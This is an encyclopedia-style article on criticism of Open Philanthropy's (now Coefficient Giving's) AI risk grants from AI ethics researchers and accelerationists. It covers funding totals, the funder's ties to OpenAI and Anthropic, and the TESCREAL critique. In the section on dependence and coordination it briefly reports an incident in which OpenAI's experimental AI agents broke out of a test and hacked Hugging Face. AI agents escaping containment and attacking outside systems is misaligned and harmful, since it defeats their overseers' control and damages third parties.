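# Criticism of Open Philanthropy's AI risk funding from AI ethics researchers and accelerationists

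## The funder, its money and its three groups of critics

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It makes grants on behalf of wealthy donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Much of the money goes to global health, farm animals and housing policy, but the organisation is also the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, such as the chance that a future AI system helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escapes human control. Its AI funding has drawn sustained attacks since about 2023 from people who otherwise agree on very little, including some who think AI already does serious harm and needs strict rules now, and others who think it needs hardly any rules.

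### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Moskovitz and Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and it partnered with GiveWell to look for giving opportunities beyond GiveWell's usual range. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

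Open Philanthropy can be called independent only with a qualification. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Critics who object to Moskovitz's money and critics who object to Open Philanthropy's are therefore mostly talking about the same money. Other donors supplied about 15% of the funds in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025.

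Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving mainly to attract more such donors. Another reason was that "open" no longer fitted. In 2014 the word referred to the organisation's unusual transparency, and staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped doing so as the organisation grew. None of the reasons it listed had to do with AI or with the organisation's critics.

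Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put total giving at $7 billion by September 2026, with $2 billion expected in that year alone. TIME's 2024 profile *Cari Tuna* reported that roughly $400 million of the $3 billion given up to then, or about 13%, had gone to AI. AI's share has since grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. That would make AI roughly a third of all giving in 2025 and perhaps half in 2026. These shares are rough because it is unclear whether the figures include grants for policy work, which many critics mind most.

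In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field, some of them at the biggest AI companies. Some grants are now much larger, including $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

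Coefficient Giving gives far more to AI safety than any other donor, although its relative lead is shrinking. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which acknowledges a good deal of guesswork, estimates that Coefficient Giving made $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest donor, made $60 million. Its estimates for 2026 are $1 billion and $350 million, with another $250 million from the new OpenAI Foundation.

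### Why it chose AI

The critics attack a set of ideas as well as the money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because vastly more people could live in the centuries ahead than are alive today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermists have reason to care about existential risk because it threatens the whole future, but people who aren't longtermists can also worry about an extinction that might come within their own lifetime. People arguing over Open Philanthropy often conflate these ideas.

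Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism and is slightly embarrassed by them. Its founders and many early employees sympathised with the movement, and it still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" but that the goal behind it is still "pretty core" to the organisation. Some of the baggage comes from Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud in 2022.

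Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, when it helped pay for a research competition that Elon Musk mostly funded. It made a larger commitment in May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He was worried about "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

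The case for the decision used the organisation's three standard criteria for choosing a cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more with "moderate robustness", but only at 1% or more with "high robustness". He argued that even a modest probability, multiplied by stakes so large, outweighed almost anything else a philanthropist could work on. Apart from Musk, hardly anyone was funding the problem. Karnofsky conceded that tractability was the weak point, since the technology might be more than a century away, in which case the work "could easily be futile". He expected AI to do more good than harm, and he did not think that the AI systems of 2016 posed the dangers he had in mind.

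In that essay, Karnofsky sorted the risks into misuse, accidents, and a remainder that included lost jobs and growing inequality. He gave the remainder lower priority because he thought such harms would probably arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders anyway. The AI ethics researchers' later criticism is largely about this sorting.

He also listed his own worries. His staff might be living in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. People he paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as they could. He thought press coverage of AI risk was already exaggerated, and that government regulation of the AI of that time would probably do more harm than good. Weiss-Blatt or an accelerationist could agree with most of this. The list shows that the funder understood how its money could encourage people to play up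 the risk, years before anyone accused it of doing so. It doesn't show that the worries came true.

### Its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in three yearly instalments, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and much less from the money itself. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later said in an interview, quoted in the forum post *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, that the board seat lasted "a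 few years".

The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Anthropic said was led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made these connections widely known. By then Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his investment would go back into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

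Some of this has changed. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, around the time the software executive Jay Kreps joined it, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. None of the seven directors on a later Anthropic list works for Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and went to work at Anthropic, as Fortune reported early the next year, so that tie has, if anything, become closer.

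Money may also begin to flow from the AI industry to Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, Smith called Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and wrote that it would probably become one of the two main channels for the philanthropy those sales would make possible. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely was not.

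### The critics

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who wrote a book about how the press turned against the technology industry and now publishes a newsletter called "AI Panic". She writes about how fear of AI spreads and who pays for it, and is best known in this debate for adding up the grants. In a December 2025 article on the website Techdirt, she described the organisations concerned with existential risk as "often well-funded by effective altruism billionaires", and named Moskovitz and Tallinn. She exempted Stop AI, the volunteer group the article was about.

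Weiss-Blatt sees a much smaller policy gap to fill than the people she writes about do. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she disputed the popular line that the law regulates sandwiches more than AI, answering that antitrust, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and employment law already apply to AI. The article is a hostile review of a documentary. In it she criticises the journalist Karen Hao, whom she counts among the film's voices on AI ethics, for claims about data centres' water use, and is as hard on her as on the people she calls "doomers".

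The field of AI ethics studies the harm that AI systems already do, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Its best-known critic of Open Philanthropy's circle is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her; Google called it a resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which she wrote with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, traces the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work that people do. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on building it and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can properly test.

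The researchers who spoke to Politico make narrower criticisms that are closer to everyday lawmaking. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, wants Congress to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She opposes licensing companies that work on advanced AI, one of the main proposals of 2023, because only a few firms could meet the terms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination by algorithms. He told Politico that Congress may get "one shot" at AI legislation before its attention moves on. If he is right, the time lawmakers spend on extinction risk leaves less for other AI issues.

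Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with few rules. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies large and small should be free to build AI as aggressively as they can, and that the government should not protect the large ones from competition. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a chip start-up, helped found the online movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. He sees faster technological growth as close to a good in itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump picked in December 2024 to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency, brought similar views to the White House, where he pushed for a single, light set of national rules that would override state laws.

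Open Philanthropy was slow to anticipate this last group. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess the risks of their systems. In Open Philanthropy's annual review for that year, Berger wrote that an organised lobby against AI safety rules had emerged and that he had not predicted its strength. He wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke it by overstepping.

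These critics would disagree about a draft privacy law. Raji would support it, Andreessen and Sacks would be suspicious of it, and Weiss-Blatt might ask what existing law fails to cover. Torres even groups accelerationists with the effective altruists they oppose, writing that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". But all the critics are suspicious of Open Philanthropy, and they make three main arguments against it, in different combinations. Weiss-Blatt and many accelerationists argue that Open Philanthropy manufactured the fear that AI will destroy humanity by funding a movement that would otherwise have stayed small. Gebru, Torres and others in AI ethics argue that the funding serves a harmful ideology and draws attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. Critics from both camps, including Raji and Sacks, argue that talk of catastrophe leads to policy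 that protects the leading AI companies, some of which have close ties to Open Philanthropy.

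## The argument that money manufactured the fear of AI

Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement warning of extinction from AI is a top-down one built by a few billionaires. Her argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them gets weaker in roughly the order given here. The first is that a few donors supply most of the movement's money, and the second is that the organisations spreading the warnings depend on it. The third is that the money produced the belief that AI could kill everyone, rather than just going to people who already held it. The fourth is that this belief is what makes the public distrust AI.

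### Adding up the money

Weiss-Blatt has published three totals for what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem, the latest in a post titled "Nearly $3 Billion".

| Date | Total | Open Philanthropy's part | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about $500 million | the largest part | grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
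| December 2024 | $1.6 billion | about $780 million | $665 million from a cryptocurrency gift; about $155 million not itemised |
| October 2026 | $2.879 billion | about $2.034 billion | other donors; the total adds commitments projected for 2026 to past grants |

She took the first total from public grant records and left out money for fairness, privacy, disinformation and other present-day concerns. A year later the total seems to have tripled, but most of the increase was a single gift from 2021. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and the institute converted them into $665 million. The gift was unrelated to Open Philanthropy. The figure is also the amount the institute received, which may be very different from what it has spent on warning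 people about AI.

Weiss-Blatt got Open Philanthropy's $780 million by adding up three of its grant categories: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She treats all three as names for AI risk, but global catastrophic risks also include pandemics and nuclear war, and the capacity-building grants pay for courses, events and career changes for people working on any of these. Counts limited to AI are about half as large. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of the field, Campos and Schiff put the grants at $330 million by 2023, and TIME's figure the following year was roughly $400 million. However, a lot of the capacity-building money recruits people into AI safety, so the best number is probably somewhere in between.

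Even the grants that are clearly about AI fund different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can hack; Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI; and studies at the think tank RAND on preventing theft of the files that make up a trained model. Weiss-Blatt's total presumably also includes the grant to OpenAI, which would be odd to describe as funding for AI doom.

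Her 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving is reasonably well supported. Adding Campos and Schiff's $330 million to the organisation's own numbers for 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives about $1.85 billion, and policy grants or the broader categories could explain the rest. But over half of that total is for 2026 alone, and some of the 2026 amount was still a projection when she published. The total was about $850 million by the end of 2025 and around $330 million in 2023. The 2023 total is the relevant one for judging whether money caused the fear of AI, because that was when the fear first filled the newspapers.

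Other critics are much less careful. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's presentation of that figure deceptive. The total equals most of what Coefficient Giving has ever given to all causes, including malaria nets, so it probably includes a great deal of spending unrelated to AI. The Post's own article gives a combined figure of $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

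Still, Weiss-Blatt is right about the first premise. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of her latest total, and for a little under 60% of what the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects five of the largest funders to give in 2026. The organisation acknowledged this in October 2025, writing that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other donors could correct its "blind spots".

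The same article compared AI safety with climate change, which received $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety got in 2024. That is a good reason to doubt that AI safety is unusually well funded. But it doesn't show that the money comes from many donors, and the gap is closing. If climate giving has stayed level, climate change gets roughly five to nine times as much as AI safety in 2026.

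### Dependence and coordination

Many of the organisations do depend on this money. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt reported that over 90% of the centre's funds came from Open Philanthropy. More recently, Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them achieve this.

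A funder in this position has power even if it never gives an order, because people who rely on one donor can guess what it will pay for next year. But that doesn't mean the groups act as one. Weiss-Blatt's map of the ecosystem has hundreds of entries, including university labs and blogs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Fortune that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt suggests (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Open Philanthropy also doesn't seem to be paying for a single message, since Campos and Schiff describe long-running quarrels inside the movement over whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm, whether to demand a pause, and whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up the technology it was supposed to make safe.

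Wang (2026) made a stronger charge in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, in October 2026, alleging in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed on 21 July that over 1,200 agents took part in the break-out. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

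Wang's case rests on personal and financial ties. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley later worked at Longview Philanthropy and now advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes technological progress, so his work there is weak evidence of a plot against it.

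Readers of the letter might well want to know about these ties. But anyone who has worked on AI safety for a decade is likely to have a similar list of old employers and acquaintances. To show premeditation, Wang would need something like plans or messages from before 21 July, and an accident at OpenAI set off the campaign. The tie to Coefficient Giving is especially indirect, since it consists of an advisory post at an institute that Coefficient Giving funds. The people who signed the letter are paid by AI companies.

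### Whether the belief came before the money

The belief that AI could be catastrophic is older than Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that an AI much smarter than people could cause enormous harm, including extinction. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran an institute for studying existential risks and brought these ideas to a wide audience with the book *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015. The early movement wasn't quite grassroots, since it already had some wealthy donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor. But it was tiny, and its founders clearly weren't raising these concerns because Moskovitz paid them to.

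The money did make the movement much bigger. Campos and Schiff write that it is "difficult to overstate the importance" of Open Philanthropy's funding, which trained researchers, paid for conferences and fellowships, and kept existing institutes going while new ones started. When ChatGPT made AI a public issue in late 2022, the movement had experts and organisations ready. Without the money, there might have been no Center for AI Safety to write the 2023 statement, and reporters looking for someone to explain the dangers of AI might have called other people more often.

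The signatures are harder to explain by money. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the top AI companies signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whose research underlies modern AI, resigned that spring from Google, one of the richest companies in the world, and gave his growing concern about AI risks as the main reason. Financial motives don't easily explain why he gave up that job.

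Weiss-Blatt has a better case against a popular statistic about what scientists think. In early 2023 activists were saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The number came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group funded by Open Philanthropy and several other donors in the movement. As Weiss-Blatt pointed out, only 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. Just 162 of them answered the question about humans failing to control AI, and 81 put the probability at 10% or higher. The question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. She is right that 81 people can't represent a whole field. But AI Impacts found its respondents through two large machine learning conferences, not the movement's own organisations, so the survey is at least weak evidence that some researchers outside the movement were worried.

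### The bait-and-switch charge

Weiss-Blatt also accuses effective altruists of hiding what they believed. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024) argues that the movement's leaders cared most about AI and extinction from the beginning, and used global poverty to attract donors and recruits. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing" effective altruism concerned with poverty from a "core" one concerned with existential risk. The rest of her evidence is mostly old posts from the movement's forums.

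Some of the posts are embarrassing, and their writers clearly thought that talking about poverty would attract more people than talking about existential risk. In 2011 an influential member wrote approvingly that a careers group should "talk about 'lives saved' with their public face" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that members "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

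Other posts in the article support a milder conclusion. In several, members complain about the practice, including one who felt that a careers adviser had a hidden agenda to push them towards AI. A 2019 guide for members recommended mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel misled. Weiss-Blatt also misreads at least one post. She says that Oliver Habryka, who manages grants in the movement, wanted it to keep supporting other causes only to preserve its public image. In the passage she quotes, Habryka's stated reason is that dropping them would break "implicit promises" to the outside world.

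The bait-and-switch charge fits Open Philanthropy much less well than it fits the movement's recruiters. Open Philanthropy announced its AI priority in public, and for years AI got only a small part of its giving. That share has since grown a lot, so someone who joined the movement for the malaria nets could reasonably feel that its priorities had moved away from theirs. But the nets are getting more money too, and the sums are too large to be plausible as bait. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026–2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). In October 2026 Coefficient Giving also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and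 biosecurity investments*, 2026).

This charge is also in tension with Weiss-Blatt's main argument. If the leaders of effective altruism already believed in AI risk in 2011 or 2012, Open Philanthropy's AI grants can't have caused that belief. At most, the grants helped them spread it.

### Grants to media

The money could have spread fear most directly through grants to media. Weiss-Blatt names two YouTube channels that Open Philanthropy funded, Kurzgesagt ($7.5 million) and Rational Animations ($4.3 million). Together, these grants make up about 1.5% of the $780 million in her 2024 count. Kurzgesagt makes animated science videos on many subjects, and the $7.5 million is the total for the channel, not the cost of its videos about AI. Rational Animations supports her argument better because AI risk is one of its main subjects. The channel also said it had discussed with Open Philanthropy how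 a video works better if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards. So the funder took an interest in how the videos would draw people in, though many funders of educational films would say something similar.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, places reporters temporarily at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows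 and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. When NBC's fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

The Examiner reported no case of a donor changing a story. Donors might still influence coverage, since paying for 16 extra reporters on AI means more stories about AI, and reporters who apply for such a fellowship may be more worried about the technology than their colleagues are. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows' work with other reporters' coverage of AI, so it is hard to tell how much difference this makes. The subjects it says the fellows covered are also surprising for a programme that supposedly spreads fear of extinction. They include self-harm, deepfakes, biased models, cheating and data centres' energy use, most of which an AI ethics researcher might have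 chosen.

The Examiner also cites The Argument, a magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The magazine later published a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies are risking the destruction of humanity. The grant's stated purpose did not include AI risk, so the review is stronger evidence that the magazine and its funder share an outlook than that the funder paid for the coverage.

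In a forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy called public argument "a small portion of the needed work" and credited most concrete progress to people working for years behind the scenes. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the small sums for the two channels fit his account.

### Public distrust of AI

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a broader claim. In a post on X he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion from Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and other effective altruists. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

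The poll shows a large difference between two countries at one moment, which could have many causes. China's government censors the press and promotes AI, and Chinese people have seen new technology arrive alongside decades of fast growth. Sacks would have a stronger case if American trust in AI had fallen as the grants grew, or if people in rich countries that the money hardly reached were as enthusiastic as the Chinese.

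Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. He cited no poll, but Weiss-Blatt has reached a similar view. In her newsletter, which Reletter's *AI PANIC* excerpts, she reported on a study of which AI harms would move the public to act, and concluded that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". If so, those narratives can't also be why Americans distrust AI. She adds that the people she calls doomers have been changing their message. A critic could therefore argue that the same money now amplifies fears about jobs or children, though it would then be amplifying worries that people already have.

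The risk of extinction from AI did get the public's attention in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, triggered the panic. Weiss-Blatt might not count Coxon as an outsider, given Anthropic's old ties to Open Philanthropy. But according to Axios, people were alarmed because the technology's own builders believed it could destroy humanity.

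In reply to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI has "enormous potential" but also poses "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This answers the suggestion that it opposes technology, but doesn't address how concentrated the funding is or whether some grantees exaggerate. The following April, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on AI-risk campaigns by online influencers, Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

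Adelstein answered more directly, telling Fortune that AI developers themselves see a chance of a few per cent that the technology causes human extinction, and that some wealthy people agreeing with them "isn't an argument against it". He is right that the source of a warning's funding doesn't show whether the warning is true. But it can be a reason to check the warning more carefully, especially when the people giving, assessing and reporting on it all have the same donor.

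## The argument that the funding serves a harmful ideology and neglects present harms

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object more to the ideas of the people who give and receive Open Philanthropy's money than to the amount. Gebru attacked those ideas in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), published the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement that was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

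*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, gives the full argument. In it, Gebru and Torres hold that seven ideologies popular in Silicon Valley share members, ideas and an origin in Anglo-American eugenics, and that people who hold them founded and financed the companies trying to build AGI. They also argue that nobody can test AGI for safety the way engineers test other products, because it has no defined use. They conclude that money for "AI safety" makes an unsafe project look respectable and diverts resources from people AI is harming now. The claim about testing does not depend on the claim about eugenics.

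### The seven ideologies

TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains the paper to general readers and sets out the links Gebru and Torres draw.

| Ideology | Central belief | Link to eugenics or its ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959 |
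| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, with free markets in charge | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on a 1996 mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself in a runaway loop and surpass humanity | Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wanted to build "transhuman AGI" |
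| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Leading figures cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ critics call scientific racism |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a way of scoring people that depended partly on IQ |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

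The connection is direct for transhumanism but much weaker for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty. The scoring system is still embarrassing because it gave low marks to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest marks to people working on AI. But it belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it is little evidence of how Open Philanthropy chose its grants.

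The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders, but that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute, objected more harshly from the left, calling the bundle a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. The paper itself acknowledges that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but its claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work.

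Torres argues that longtermism's arithmetic makes it dangerous. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. On this reasoning, even that tiny reduction would outweigh any present suffering. Torres fears that people who reason this way and expect a future paradise will excuse almost anything.

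According to Brennan, philosophers in these movements usually treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and the people who worry about AI expect it within decades, so they don't need 10^58 descendants to justify the worry. That description fits Open Philanthropy well. Karnofsky's 2016 case didn't rest on a tiny probability, and a donor who followed Bostrom's arithmetic wouldn't buy malaria nets. Brennan calls Open Philanthropy's mix of causes a "portfolio". It has shifted heavily towards AI in recent years, but Open Philanthropy still spends a very large sum on causes that the arithmetic wouldn't justify.

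Brennan adds that Torres objects to things social movements ordinarily do: raising money, advising governments, and telling members how to talk to journalists. This point is strong, but the reply is weaker towards the end, where Brennan mostly attacks Torres's own hopes for an end to economic growth. The criticism of longtermism could be correct even if those hopes are terrible.

### One family, two opposite policies

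In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event with Gebru and Torres, Torres describes a future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies that accelerationists and AI safety advocates supposedly both want. The two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. Marc Andreessen seems to have liked the label "TESCREAList", and Truthdig also reported that his Twitter profile used it for a while.

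Gebru sees the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as two aspects of the same outlook. She says a few rich men keep panicking about who controls the most powerful AI and then starting another company to build it. Her main example is Elon Musk, who warned about AI and helped found OpenAI after Google bought the AI company DeepMind. In 2023, he signed a letter calling for a pause, then launched his own company, xAI, within months.

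Brennan accepts part of this. Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. But it still matters which party wins. Andreessen wants AI developed as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants research stopped, so funding one side's work is very different from funding the other's, despite their shared assumptions.

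### Who paid for the AGI companies

Open Philanthropy is a small part of the paper's history of the AGI companies. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres cite its grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. They also list Moskovitz as a top contributor to MIRI and an early investor in Anthropic.

The connection to xAI is weak. According to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, Open Philanthropy awarded that money in November 2022 for the centre's general work, and xAI didn't exist until the next year. The OpenAI grant is better evidence, because Open Philanthropy was directly supporting an organisation whose stated goal was AGI. However, the grant was a small part of OpenAI's funding, equal to 3% of the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged at the start and 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft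 had reportedly invested by 2023.

The paper's wider claim, that believers in these ideologies financed the early companies, is better supported. DeepMind's first backers included Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Thiel after a conference about the singularity. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Without these people, AGI research might well have stayed unfashionable for longer.

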